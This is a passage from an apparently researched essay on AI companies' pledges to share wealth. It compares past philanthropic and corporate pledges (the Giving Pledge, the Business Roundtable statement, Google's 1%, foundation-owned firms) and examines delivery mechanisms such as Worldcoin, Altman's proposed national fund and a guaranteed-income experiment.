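When the recapitalization closed, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. As Foundation directors they were supposed to serve the charity, and as company directors to balance its mission against shareholders' interests. If they come to think mainly as company directors, the Foundation's power to dismiss them is of little use, because they would have to dismiss themselves. The attorneys general required yearly training on these duties, but it will help only directors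 who want to keep the two roles separate.

They also required that a second director serve only on the Foundation's board by October 28, 2026. On September 9 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. The committee would probably not have chosen him if it wanted only to approve releases.

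Christiano did not mention a seat on the company's board. If he has none, his appointment seems to satisfy Delaware's condition that two directors serve only the Foundation. Under California's narrower memorandum, one "current" director besides Kolter will serve only the Foundation, which literally means someone who was already on the board in October 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have announced which of those directors, if any, left the company's board before the deadline.

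### Waiting for a public listing

A public listing would make the Foundation's shares easier to sell and would probably force OpenAI to publish the terms of the warrant. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. In September, Altman ruled out listing that year, telling Fortune it would be "ill-advised" given everything happening with safety (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

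EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest in a larger round at $1.4 trillion or more. At the lower valuation, a 22% stake would be worth about $275 billion, and giving away 5% of it each year would mean nearly $14 billion in annual grants.

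## Estimating delivery from earlier pledges by billionaires and corporations

It is too early to know how much of its fortune the OpenAI Foundation will give away, or whether Anthropic's founders will give away 80% of their stock. Rich people and large companies have made similar promises before, and some are old enough to check. How often they kept them gives a base rate, a starting estimate that a forecaster adjusts for differences in the new case.

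Each older promise resembles a different kind of AI pledge. Billionaires sign the Giving Pledge as individuals, much as Anthropic's founders made their own pledges. The Business Roundtable's 2019 statement is closer to the public purpose in a public benefit corporation's charter. Google's 2004 promise of equity is the best precedent for Anthropic's fund, and the best precedents for the OpenAI Foundation are European foundations that own large companies.

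### What the Giving Pledge asks

Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. People worth at least $1 billion, or who would be if not for their giving, promise most of their wealth to charitable causes during their lives or in their wills. The Giving Pledge's *Fact Sheet* (2026) counts more than 250 signatories from 30 countries. Sam Altman and his husband signed in 2024, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Husband Among New Giving Pledge Signers* (2024).

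Signatories choose their own causes and give "at their own pace", with death as the only deadline. Many publish a letter explaining their reasons, but they sign no contract with a charity, so no charity can sue them for the money. The pledge also does not specify when to value their wealth, and the choice of date makes a large difference to which signatories have kept the pledge.

### Who has met it

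Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, a review for the Institute for Policy Studies, a research center that favors higher taxes on large fortunes. They counted 256 signatories, treating a couple as one, and focused on two American groups: the 57 who signed in 2010, and the 22 signatories from any year who had since died.

The Pledge does not track what its members give, so Collins and colleagues used foundations' tax returns, press releases and published wealth estimates. They divided each signatory's gifts by the sum of those gifts and their remaining wealth.

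| Group | Number | Gave at least half | Average share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living 2010 signatories who are still billionaires | 32 | 1 | 17.8% |
| Signatories who have died | 22 | 8 | 43% |

Laura and John Arnold were the only living pledgers who had met their pledge. They had given away an estimated $4.76 billion and kept $2.93 billion. The other 31 would have had to give another $367 billion between them to have given away half of their wealth. Of the pledgers who had died, only Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, gave away his whole $8 billion fortune.

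The figure of one in 32 understates the living signatories' record, because it excludes anyone who gave so much that they stopped being a billionaire. Collins and colleagues think seven of the original signatories stopped being billionaires partly through giving and partly because their assets lost value. If all seven gave away at least half their wealth, the count would be eight of the 43 original signatories still living. The signatories also did not promise to finish by 2025.

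Pledgers who have died are a fairer test, but the figures for them have problems too. The review counts 22 of them, but the eight who met the pledge and the 13 who didn't add up to 21. It also puts the combined wealth of all 22 at $43.4 billion, but that of 14 of them at $59 billion. Some estates were still unsettled. The best estimate available is that about a third met the pledge, and it could easily be wrong by several people.

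### Fortunes that grew faster than the giving

The 32 remaining billionaires were worth $908 billion in 2025, 283% more than in 2010, or 166% more after inflation. Only three had become poorer. The wealth of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan had grown by more than 4,000%. Collins and colleagues think many signatories fell short simply because their assets grew too quickly.

Growth in a signer's wealth also distorts the review's measure. Suppose a woman worth $10 billion gives away half on the day she signs, and the $5 billion she keeps grows to $20 billion. Her gifts are now $5 billion out of $25 billion, so she appears to have given only 20%.

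Something similar happened to Buffett, who has died at 96. He gave away at least $66 billion of stock, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Warren Buffett, Legendary Investor and Philanthropist, Dies at 96* (2026), and IBTimes UK's *'Not Guilt, but Rather Gratitude'* (2026) values his remaining shares at about $156.6 billion. By the review's formula, he gave 30% in his lifetime. Counted in shares, however, he gave away more than half. He owned about 475,000 Class A shares of his company, Berkshire Hathaway, when he began his large gifts in 2006, and fewer than 200,000 when he died.

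A pledge of a fixed percentage of shares, like that of Anthropic's founders, avoids this problem because the gift grows with the share price, but the donor can still delay giving.

### Gifts that stay in the family

The original signatories had given an estimated $206 billion by 2025. About $164 billion (80%) went to private foundations, mostly ones that the donors or their relatives control. At least another $5 billion went to donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that let the donor recommend grants. These funds do not have to name their donors, so the true figure is probably higher. In both cases the donor can take a tax deduction immediately, while the charities that do the work may wait years for the money.

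Foundations don't always wait long to give money away. The 44 foundations of the living original Giving Pledge signatories held $120 billion in 2023, and the median foundation paid out 9.2% that year, compared with the legal minimum of 5%. The objection that donors keep their power is harder to answer, because a family that controls a foundation still decides who gets the money.

The Pledge replied that the review relied on incomplete data and excluded gifts to foundations (Fortune, 2025). The data are incomplete, as Collins and colleagues concede, because many donors give anonymously. The claim about foundations seems mistaken, because gifts to them make up most of the review's total. Taryn Jensen, the Pledge's interim lead, said in March 2026 that many signatories had already met their commitments. Outsiders can't check this without a list of names and amounts.

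Enthusiasm for the Giving Pledge has faded since its early years. *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026) counts four new signatories in 2024 and 14 in 2025, compared with more than 3,400 billionaires worldwide. Thiel, a technology investor, said he had "gently encouraged" people to withdraw, and that most of the signatories he had talked to regretted signing. The economist Tyler Cowen welcomed the retreat in *Good Riddance to the 'Giving Pledge'* (2026). Entrepreneur's *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as 'Billionaire Backlash' Grows* reports that Buffett still called the Pledge "quite a success".

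There is less evidence of formal withdrawals in 2026 than these headlines suggest. The May version of The Giving Pledge's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists Slovenia among the signatories' countries, but the July version does not. This might mean that a signatory left the pledge or only moved to another country.

### Buffett's "irrevocable" pledge

Buffett had also made a much more specific promise, which he called "irrevocable". In 2006 he set aside Berkshire stock for the Gates Foundation and pledged to give the foundation 5% of the remaining shares each year, as long as Bill Gates or Melinda French Gates was alive and active there.

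Warren Buffett stopped giving to the Gates Foundation in July 2026, after $48 billion of gifts and a falling-out with Bill Gates, according to *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation, Warren Buffett is quietly* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He instead gave that year's 12 million Class B shares, worth just under $6 billion, to four foundations that his family runs or is closely tied to. He promised to give them the rest of his stock by the end of 2034.

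This change didn't reduce the total given to charity, but the Gates Foundation lost a gift of several billion dollars a year. A similar change would matter more if laid-off workers were relying on an AI pledge, because the donor could keep giving the full amount but stop giving it to them.

### The Business Roundtable's statement

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, had held since 1997 that companies exist principally to serve their shareholders. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a new statement committing them to "deliver value to all" of their stakeholders, including customers, employees, suppliers and communities. Like OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity, the statement did not specify how much anyone would receive.

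Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *'Stakeholder' Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show*, argued that an executive who planned a real change of purpose would have consulted the board. They asked the signatories' companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 companies that answered, 47 said the board had not approved it.

The same two law professors then looked for changes on paper. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, collected more than 600 documents from 128 public companies that had signed, covering the two years after the statement:

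- Most of the companies had updated their governance guidelines, but almost none changed how they described the company's purpose. A majority of the updated guidelines reaffirmed that shareholders come first.
- Shareholders of 26 companies proposed steps to carry out the statement. All 26 companies opposed them, and most said that signing required no changes.
- Only one company's bylaws mentioned other stakeholders in any relevant way.
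- No company tied its directors' pay to how it treated stakeholders.

A third test examined the terms on which companies were sold. More than thirty states let directors consider workers and communities when they negotiate a sale. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, Bebchuk, Tallarita and Kobi Kastiel studied over 100 sales to private equity firms under these laws. Directors got good terms for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but very little protection for anyone else. The study shows how directors tend to use this freedom, but it doesn't show whether the Roundtable signatories kept their word, because the sales took place over two decades and many of the companies had no connection to the Roundtable.

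Documents and sale terms may not show how a company treats people. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, looked at conduct directly by comparing penalties for breaking federal law at 141 signatory companies and 3,961 others. They gave more weight to the non-signatories that most resembled the signatories in size, profitability, growth, debt and other traits, and compared 2018 with 2020.

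A signatory was 21.2 percentage points more likely than its peers to have any violation in a given year. The gap was 14.3 points for labor violations and 10.8 for environmental ones. Signatories did not improve relative to their peers after signing, and comparing 2017–18 with 2020–21 gave much the same result. The weighting may have missed some differences between signatories and their peers, such as how often inspectors visit, so the study is better evidence that signatories failed to improve than that they behaved worse than their peers.

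### The case for the signatories

The companies' defenders can reply that the statement described what good companies were already doing, and that a firm that already treats its workers well has no reason to rewrite its bylaws. This is a good answer to the study of documents, but it makes the companies' records of violations more important, and signatories' records looked worse than those of similar firms even before they signed.

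Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, argue that investors can learn from who signed the statement. Executives who sign and then mistreat workers risk public embarrassment, they reason, so sincere executives should be more willing to sign than insincere ones. They found that signatories scored higher in 2019 on commercial ratings of how companies treat workers, communities and the environment. Signing also predicted later improvement in the scores for workers and communities.

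Raghunandan and Rajgopal found higher ratings too, but their earlier research suggests that these ratings mostly measure how much a company discloses. Dammann and Lawrence also found that signatories were slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, a result that avoids this objection. The statement may therefore have revealed something about the executives who signed it, but there is little evidence that it gave workers anything they would not have had otherwise.

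### Google's 1%

Google made a more specific promise before it went public in 2004. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, told investors that they intended to give a new foundation employees' time and about 1% of Google's equity and profits "in some form". They hoped the foundation would one day do more for the world than Google itself.

In 2005 Google said the equity it had pledged amounted to 3 million shares, then worth about $900 million, and gave its foundation $90 million in cash. It ran most of its philanthropy through Google.org, a division of the company that could also invest in businesses and lobby. Google appears never to have transferred the 3 million shares to an independent charity. After stock splits, they would now be 120 million shares, worth $36 billion at $300 each, roughly the share price at the start of 2026.

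The promise about profits is harder to judge. In 2017 Google committed $1 billion in grants over five years. Its parent company, Alphabet, earned about $241 billion from 2018 through 2022, and 1% of that is $2.4 billion. The phrase "in some form" lets Google count almost anything, so other grants, free advertising and employees' time might make up the difference. A critic therefore could not prove that Google broke its promise, though Google would also have trouble proving that it kept it.

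Anthropic's fund has a similar design, but Anthropic has gone further than Google by issuing the shares and stating their number in a securities filing. Both companies kept control of their gifts.

### Contracts and foundations that own companies

Founders Pledge, a charity that began in London in 2015, asks entrepreneurs to sign a legally binding promise to donate a chosen percentage of what they personally make from selling their business. The donation comes due when the founder has cash, which removes one of the usual reasons for delay, and the charity could enforce the promise.

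Its members have pledged roughly $10 billion and given a little over $1 billion. Many startups fail and others haven't been sold yet, so the difference doesn't measure broken promises. The share of founders who sold and then paid in full would be the most useful figure, but no independent review of that seems to exist.

Some owners have gone further and given the company itself to a foundation. The Danish brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 and left it his brewery when he died in 1887. The foundation still controls Carlsberg and pays for scientific research. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, also Danish, has about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk. In 2025 it used those votes to replace most of the company's board after a disagreement.

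Control has not made the Novo Nordisk Foundation spend quickly. In 2024 it awarded about 10 billion kroner (roughly $1.4 billion) in grants, about 1% of its assets. The OpenAI Foundation's recent grants have been at about the same rate.

A charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares in the German engineering company Bosch, while a trust made up largely of current and former business leaders holds nearly all the votes. The foundation has received dividends for decades under this arrangement, which shows that a charity can receive money reliably without controlling the company, provided it actually owns the shares. Foundations like this one are well known partly because they lasted, so their record can't be used to estimate how often such arrangements fail.

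### What separates the promises that paid

| Promise | Amount | When due | Who could demand payment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving Pledge | At least half of a person's wealth | By death | Nobody | About a third of those who died met it |
| Buffett to the Gates Foundation | 5% of the remaining stock | Every year | Possibly the foundation | $48 billion, then nothing |
| Business Roundtable | None | None | Nobody | No clear change in conduct |
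| Google | About 1% of equity and profits | None | Nobody | Some cash, but apparently no transfer of the shares |
| Founders Pledge | A percentage of sale proceeds | When the founder sells | The charity | Over $1 billion, with no known rate of default |
| Foundation-owned companies | A large block of shares | At the transfer | The foundation already owns them | Decades of grants |

Google's pledge named an amount, but that wasn't enough to ensure delivery. Yearly deadlines worked better for Buffett's pledge to the Gates Foundation, which had received $48 billion by the time he changed his mind. If he had promised the whole sum in his will instead, the foundation might have received nothing.

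Transferring assets early seems to matter most. The venture capitalist John Doerr and his wife, Anne, gave their foundation $34 million between 2001 and 2016, largely in shares of fast-growing companies such as Amazon and Google. Collins and colleagues estimate that the foundation has made $583 million in grants, and it still had $227 million. The foundation benefited from the companies' growth because it already owned the shares, though Collins and colleagues criticize the Doerrs for giving so little of a $12 billion fortune. Feeney went furthest, transferring nearly all of his stake in the duty-free business to his foundation in 1984, long before the Giving Pledge.

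Structure may not fully explain why some pledges are delivered, since people who are determined to give are also more willing to hand over their shares early. This hardly matters for predicting what a donor will do, but an official negotiating with a reluctant company can't assume that better terms would make it as generous as Feeney. A completed transfer would at least prevent the company's later managers from keeping the shares.

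### A rough estimate for AI pledges

A reasonable starting estimate is that a rich person has a one in three chance of fully keeping an unenforceable promise to give away half of a fortune. This is based on only 22 pledgers who have died, so even if they were a random sample, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 57%. A promise to give away 80%, like the Anthropic founders', is harder to keep, so a chance of one in four or five seems more realistic.

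The share of pledged money that is delivered may be higher than the success rate, because people who fall short still give something. If the eight signatories who met the pledge gave away three-quarters of their wealth on average, the others must have given about a quarter to produce the overall average of 43%. Those others would then have delivered about half of what they promised, and the group as a whole about 70%, not counting gifts beyond the promised half of their wealth.

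The Roundtable's record suggests that a corporate statement that names no amount will produce almost nothing new. Default is a small risk when an independent charity already owns the shares, and the main uncertainties are the share price and how fast the charity spends. With the same assets, a charity that pays out 9% a year gives nine times as much at first as one that pays out 1%.

The Giving Pledge is voluntary, and only about 13% of American billionaires have signed it. Signatories are probably more generous than other billionaires, although the investor George Soros never signed and has given away 76% of his fortune, according to Forbes figures in Fortune (2026). AI founders who make pledges also do so voluntarily, so the Giving Pledge is a fairer comparison for them than for a company that promises money under political pressure. These founders are also much younger than most of the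 signatories who have died, and have decades to give more or change their minds.

The record will also change as more estates settle. If Buffett's children distribute his stock as he planned, he will be the ninth success among 23 pledgers who have died, which raises the success rate only from 36% to 39%. But his remaining shares are worth more than three times the other 22 fortunes combined, which the review puts at $43.4 billion, so his estate alone could turn a disappointing record into a good one when measured in dollars.

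## Checking how the money would reach people: Worldcoin and basic-income projects

Dividing billions of dollars among millions of people is much harder than giving it to one foundation, which Warren Buffett could do by transferring stock once a year. In 2026, American politicians proposed public funds that would hold stakes in AI companies, but Fortune (2026) reports that they had not decided how an "AI dividend" would reach households.

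A payment system for a large population needs at least four things:

- Proof that each recipient is a real person who has enrolled only once. Otherwise a man who enrolls under 50 names collects 50 payments.
- A way to pay, such as a bank transfer or mobile phone, that also works for poor people.
- Funds that last as long as people need the payments.
- Someone who answers complaints and can restore payments to a person whom the system has wrongly cut off.

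Sam Altman has been involved in several projects that address parts of this list. He co-founded Worldcoin, proposed a national fund that would pay every American adult, and helped pay for a large experiment in giving people cash.

### How Worldcoin counts people

Worldcoin, now called World, had signed up 130,000 people by October 2021, according to Fortune (2021). It launched its cryptocurrency in July 2023. The company Tools for Humanity developed the technology, and a nonprofit, the World Foundation, looks after the network and its supply of tokens.

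To join, a person looks into the Orb, a shiny ball that Fortune (2023) compares to a large grapefruit. It photographs the irises, the colored rings around the pupils. The fine texture of the iris differs even between identical twins. Cryptography Engineering's *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin* explains that the Orb also tests whether the eyes belong to a living human, then reduces the images to an "iris code". Annett, Keagle and Giordano, writing for the US National Defense University, say the code is 12,800 digits long.

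Two scans of the same eye never produce exactly the same code, because the light and the angle vary. The system therefore counts how many digits differ between a new code and each stored code. Codes from two different eyes differ in about half their digits, as two series of coin tosses would, while codes from the same eye differ in far fewer. If a new code is too close to a stored one, the system treats it as a second attempt by the same person and rejects it.

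Checking that nobody enrolls twice gets harder as more people join, because the system compares every newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If it wrongly matched two strangers once in a billion comparisons, it would turn away about 1.8% of honest newcomers once 18 million people had enrolled. With 8 billion enrolled, a newcomer would match eight strangers on average, and almost nobody else could join. Keeping wrongful refusals to 1% at that size would require an error rate of about one in 800 billion comparisons. Using both eyes reduces errors, but a system for everyone on Earth would still need a good way to handle appeals.

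"Proof of personhood" means evidence that an account belongs to one unique human. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* distinguishes this from proof that a user is over 18, is a US citizen or is a particular named person. If a benefit-sharing pledge promised money to laid-off programmers, an iris code could stop someone from claiming twice, but it couldn't show that she was a programmer or had been laid off. It would be enough only if the pledge paid every human being.

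### What a grant is worth

At launch, each verified user outside the United States could claim 25 tokens. The price that day was around $2.76, according to Fortune (2023), so the grant was worth about $69. Users could claim more tokens later. Blockworks' *World’s killer consumer app might be UBI* calculated an average of about 50 tokens per user, when a token traded for roughly a dollar.

The price has since fallen much further. The table takes the high and low from CoinMarketCap's *Worldcoin price*, and the November price from EconoTimes' *Worldcoin (WLD) Down 10.94% Over 24 Hours in Latest Market Data*.

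| Date | Price of a token | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 24, 2023 (launch) | $2.76 | $69 | $138 |
| March 10, 2024 (highest) | $11.82 | $296 | $591 |
| May 17, 2026 (lowest) | $0.23 | $6 | $11 |
| November 5, 2026 | $0.34 | $8 | $17 |

Users who sold their tokens quickly in March 2024 made good money from a minute-long Orb scan, but those who kept them, as believers in shared ownership might, lost nearly all of that value.

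Altman and his co-founder, Alex Blania, wrote at the launch that the project might eventually show "a potential path to AI-funded UBI", or universal basic income. But the grants do not come from AI profits. A token carries no claim on OpenAI's earnings and is worth only what another buyer will pay for it. World (2025) describes the token as distributing ownership of the network to every human, which would not give them a share in an AI company.

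The founders capped the supply at 10 billion tokens for 15 years, after which the network's governing process can increase it by up to 1.5% a year. According to CoinDesk's *Worldcoin Releases Tokenomics, Report Geofenced for Some Countries* (2023), they set aside 75% of the tokens for the community, 13.5% for investors in Tools for Humanity, 9.8% for the initial development team and 1.7% for a reserve. The insiders' share had risen from 20% to 25% before the launch.

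"Community" covers more than grants to users. Crowdfund Insider's *World Foundation Remains Focused on Building WLD-Native Economy Across World Protocol* reports that the Foundation also pays Orb operators, developers and business partners in tokens where it can. If the average grant is still about 50 tokens, 18 million users have received about 900 million tokens, or 9% of the supply. The investors and the development team are due 23.3%.

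PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* reports more than 18 million verified people in July 2026, about one in 450 worldwide. Axios's *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) puts the April count at 17.9 million, about 1.1 million of them in North America.

The project funds itself largely by selling more tokens. In 2025 it raised $135 million, mostly from two early backers, Andreessen Horowitz and Bain Capital Crypto. It later sold another $65 million worth, at an average of 27 cents each, to pay for Orbs, according to Biometric Update's *World raises $65M in token liquidation to fund more biometric Orbs*. That sale used about 239 million tokens, enough for 9.6 million starting grants. A third sale, led by the venture firm Pantera Capital, raised $52.5 million in July 2026. Those buyers must hold their tokens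 for a year, according to *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026).

None of this could support a basic income. Paying 18 million people $1,000 a month would cost $216 billion a year. At the November price, all 10 billion tokens, including those that insiders hold, were worth $3.4 billion. That would cover less than six days of payments, even if all the tokens could be sold without lowering the price. Dividing the $3.4 billion equally among everyone alive would give each person about 41 cents.

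The Foundation wants to fund itself instead with fees from companies that use its identity checks. Zoom, Tinder and DocuSign are among those that have added them, and in October 2026 World launched a version for banks. *World launches World ID suite for banks* (Abrams, 2026) reports that World named some design partners but no bank that had started using the product. If the plan succeeds, World will be a useful identity business, but the fees would pay for a basic income only if they were enormous and the Foundation passed them on.

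### What regulators ordered

Regulators have mostly objected to the scans rather than the tokens. Fintech News Singapore reports that authorities in Spain, Portugal and Hong Kong ordered suspensions. Several other countries have also acted.

| Place | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | August 2023 | The government suspended enrollment |
| Kenya | May 2025 | The High Court ruled the data collection unlawful and ordered deletion |
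| Spain | March 2024 | The data protection agency ordered a temporary stop after complaints about poor information, children's data and the difficulty of withdrawing consent |
| Portugal | March 2024 | The regulator ordered a 90-day stop, mainly over children's data |
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | The privacy commissioner found the face and iris images unnecessary and excessive, and ordered collection to end |
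| South Korea | September 2024 | The privacy commission imposed fines of about 1.1 billion won ($830,000) over inadequate notice and transfers of data abroad |
| Germany (Bavaria) | December 2024 | The regulator ordered a proper deletion procedure and the erasure of some data |
| Brazil | January 2025 | The regulator banned payment for iris scans |
| Philippines, Colombia | October 2025 | Regulators ordered the scans to stop |
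| Thailand | November 2025 | The authorities ordered a halt and the deletion of about 1.2 million people's data |

The Bavarian decision matters for the whole European Union because Tools for Humanity has its European base in Bavaria. The South Korean decision was milder than most because the commission let the project continue if it corrected its practices.

Worldcoin has generally replied that it obeys the law and does not need to know who anyone is. It challenged the Spanish order in court without success and appealed the Bavarian one. It also changed how it handles users' data. At first, The Conversation reported, users could either let Worldcoin store their iris images or have the Orb delete them, which meant they might have to return for another scan. In 2024 the project stopped offering to store the images and began sending an encrypted copy to the user's phone. It also let people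 request deletion of their iris codes and added age checks at Orb sites.

In a more ambitious change, Worldcoin split each iris code into pieces and gave them to separate holders. To hide the number 7, for example, it might give 52 to one holder and −45 to another. Neither number reveals the 7 on its own, but the holders can do calculations on their pieces and combine only the results, so they can tell whether two irises match without any of them seeing a code. Worldcoin then deleted the old collection of complete codes.

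This is a real improvement, because a thief would have to break into several organizations instead of one, and nobody can replace a stolen iris the way they would a stolen password. It does less to address Brazil's objection that payment can distort the consent of people who need the money. Regulators in Kenya and the Philippines raised similar concerns. Almost anyone can afford to refuse $8, but few poor people could refuse a scan if the grant became a basic income of $1,000 a month. The objection would therefore become stronger as the project came closer to its original goal.

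### Altman's plan for a national fund

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed a far larger source of money. He expected AI to make many goods cheap by doing the work people now do, and to move power from workers to the owners of companies and land. In GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, a transcript of a discussion with two economists, he predicted that the cost of intelligence would halve every 18 months or two years.

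His answer was the American Equity Fund. According to minami's *Summary*, a blogger's outline of the essay, every year large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and private landowners would pay it 2.5% of their land's value in dollars. The fund would distribute both to every adult citizen.

Scrapbox's *Moore's Law for Everything* records the plan's estimates that companies are worth about $50 trillion and private land $30 trillion. A 2.5% tax on both would raise $2 trillion a year, or $8,000 for each of 250 million adults. Altman assumed that both values would double within a decade, which would raise the payment to $16,000. He reduced that figure to about $13,500 because the tax itself would lower share and land prices.

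The levy on companies would be much heavier than any AI developer's pledge. If a company issued new shares to pay it, the original owners would hold about 78% of the company after ten years and half after 28. Anthropic's one-time pledge of 5% equals roughly two years of the levy. At its offer price, Anthropic would owe about $37.5 billion in shares every year, whether or not it had made a profit.

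A company also could not withdraw from the levy, choose the recipients or delay paying until it had a windfall. Congress would set the rate, and an adult who didn't receive the payment would have a legal claim to it. Altman also suggested a constitutional amendment to fix the range of the tax, so that voters could not keep raising their own payments. Of the four requirements, his plan best meets the one for funding. It could also use the tax agency's existing records and courts, although somebody would have to value every plot of land in the country. Its clearest limit is that it covers only Americans, while people anywhere may lose their jobs to AI.

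But an essay doesn't commit anyone to carrying out its proposals. OpenAI's arrangements never included a 2.5% annual transfer of shares to citizens, and no Congress has come close to enacting one.

### Sharing computing power

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Altman wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, resell or donate to a cause such as cancer research.

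A share of computing power is attractive because it might keep its value in a world where AI does most of the work and wages are a poor measure of what people can afford. People could also use their share to produce things, for example by running a small business. A check for the same amount might not allow that if the developers had sold all their capacity to large customers.

How much money people could get by selling their computing allowance depends on whether they receive a fixed amount of computing or a fixed share of the total. If the price of intelligence halves every two years, as Altman expects, a fixed amount that sells for $1,000 a year today would sell for about $31 ten years later. It would do the same work, but the money from selling it would cover very little rent. A fixed share would hold its value better if the total grew fast enough.

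Compute also leaves recipients more dependent on the supplier than cash does. A person can spend dollars on food, medicine or a rival's product, but could use a share of OpenAI's computers only under OpenAI's rules, and would have to find a buyer for it before buying groceries. The resale market would attract people with many false identities, so the scheme would need proof of personhood at least as much as a cash payment would. Altman has published no plan for who would run the scheme.

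### What $1,000 a month did

The cash experiment has produced better evidence than any of these plans. Altman began it in 2016, when he ran the startup investor Y Combinator, and a nonprofit called OpenResearch carried it out. He gave about $14 million of the experiment's roughly $60 million budget.

The researchers recruited 3,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. They randomly chose 1,000 to receive $1,000 a month for three years, beginning in late 2020, and gave the other 2,000 $50 a month for comparison. Because the choice was random, the larger payment probably caused any clear difference between the groups.

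In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported that people who received $1,000 a month earned about $1,500 a year less than the comparison group, not counting the payments. Their earnings fell by about 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. They worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, and their labor force participation was two percentage points lower, or nearly four in a later revision of the paper. They spent most of the freed time on leisure. The researchers found no improvement in the quality of work, though they had hoped the money might let people hold out for better jobs.

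Recipients spent about $310 more a month than the comparison group, with the largest increases on food, rent and transportation. They also gave more to friends and relatives, and more of them moved. Their savings rose somewhat, but so did their debts, so they did not end up clearly wealthier.

In *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), Sarah Miller and colleagues found that recipients had less stress and more reliable access to food in the first year, but these gains had faded by the second. Recipients also used more medical care. Blood tests and surveys showed no improvement in physical health, although three years may be too short for some benefits to appear. A 2025 paper on participants' children found little effect on most measures of school performance.

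In another paper, more relevant to power, David Broockman and colleagues tested whether the payments changed people's politics and found little or no effect on whether they voted or what they believed. Over the three years, an extra $1,000 a month mostly did not lead these people to take a greater part in public life, though some defenders of basic income hope such payments will give people the time and confidence to do so.

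The results disappointed some supporters, but they are a weak argument against paying people. Recipients worked about eight fewer days a year and gained food, better housing and time. The drop in work also matters less in the situation that AI developers warn about, because a person who has already lost a job to AI can't respond to a payment by leaving it. But a temporary payment to 1,000 people can't show what would happen to rents, prices and wages if everyone received it permanently.

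The experiment also can't show who should fund the payments or whether the funder's power is legitimate, since recipients would have bought the same groceries with money from a tax, an oil company or a lottery. Cost is another problem, because the $70 billion in Anthropic's fund would run out after repeating the treatment for about 1.9 million people, fewer than 1% of American adults.

### The power to run the list

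Whoever operates a payment system decides, in practice, who counts as a recipient. This hardly matters in a study with 3,000 volunteers, because the researchers know them and can call them, but an operator paying millions of people leaves most of these decisions to its software.

India has tried this on the largest scale with Aadhaar, a national identity system that holds fingerprints and iris scans for more than a billion people. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the state of Jharkhand's introduction of an Aadhaar requirement for subsidized food, in a randomized experiment covering 15 million people. The requirement alone did not reduce theft from the program. People who had not linked an identity number to their ration card, often among the poorest, lost about 10% of their benefits on average. When the state later used the new records to cut supplies to dishonest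 shops, theft fell sharply, but honest recipients lost food too.

A private operator could make the same mistakes with fewer people to stop it. Worldcoin promised in 2023 to give up much of its control. Other manufacturers would make Orbs, developers could invent ways to verify people without iris scans, and a voting body of members would take over decisions, according to Fortune (2023). In July 2026 the Foundation still described an open, decentralized network as an aim.

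Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, pointed out in 2023 that outsiders cannot easily confirm that a device like the Orb has no hidden back door. Even if all the published software were perfect, a dishonest manufacturer could enroll ten million nonexistent people and collect their payments.

An operator can also use the payments to sell other things. World's app holds users' money, chats and games and can receive their paychecks, which led Privacy Guides (2025) to conclude that World wants to be "the center of it all". A user who deletes the app today loses a few dollars, but someone who relied on its payments for rent would find it hard to leave and might hesitate to criticize a company that could suspend their account. Altman also leads OpenAI, whose models help make fake people online convincing, so he would gain influence from both the problem and the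 proposed solution.

Governments hold comparable power over pensions and welfare, and some abuse it. That power is usually tolerable because claimants can appeal to someone the agency does not control. In 2018 India's Supreme Court let the state keep using Aadhaar for welfare but struck down the rule that let private companies demand it. Privacy regulators and the Kenyan court have given World's users some similar protection, but neither can order World to keep paying anyone.

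A developer can give money away without building any of this. Alaska pays its yearly dividend using ordinary applications and proof of residence. In April 2020 Togo, one of the world's poorest countries, began sending emergency cash to people's mobile phones within weeks of its first pandemic restrictions, using its voter register to verify identities. Some people without voter cards missed out, which an iris scan might have prevented. But the register already existed, and the people on it did not have to entrust a record of their eyes to the company supplying the money.

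## Checking who would benefit and who would decide

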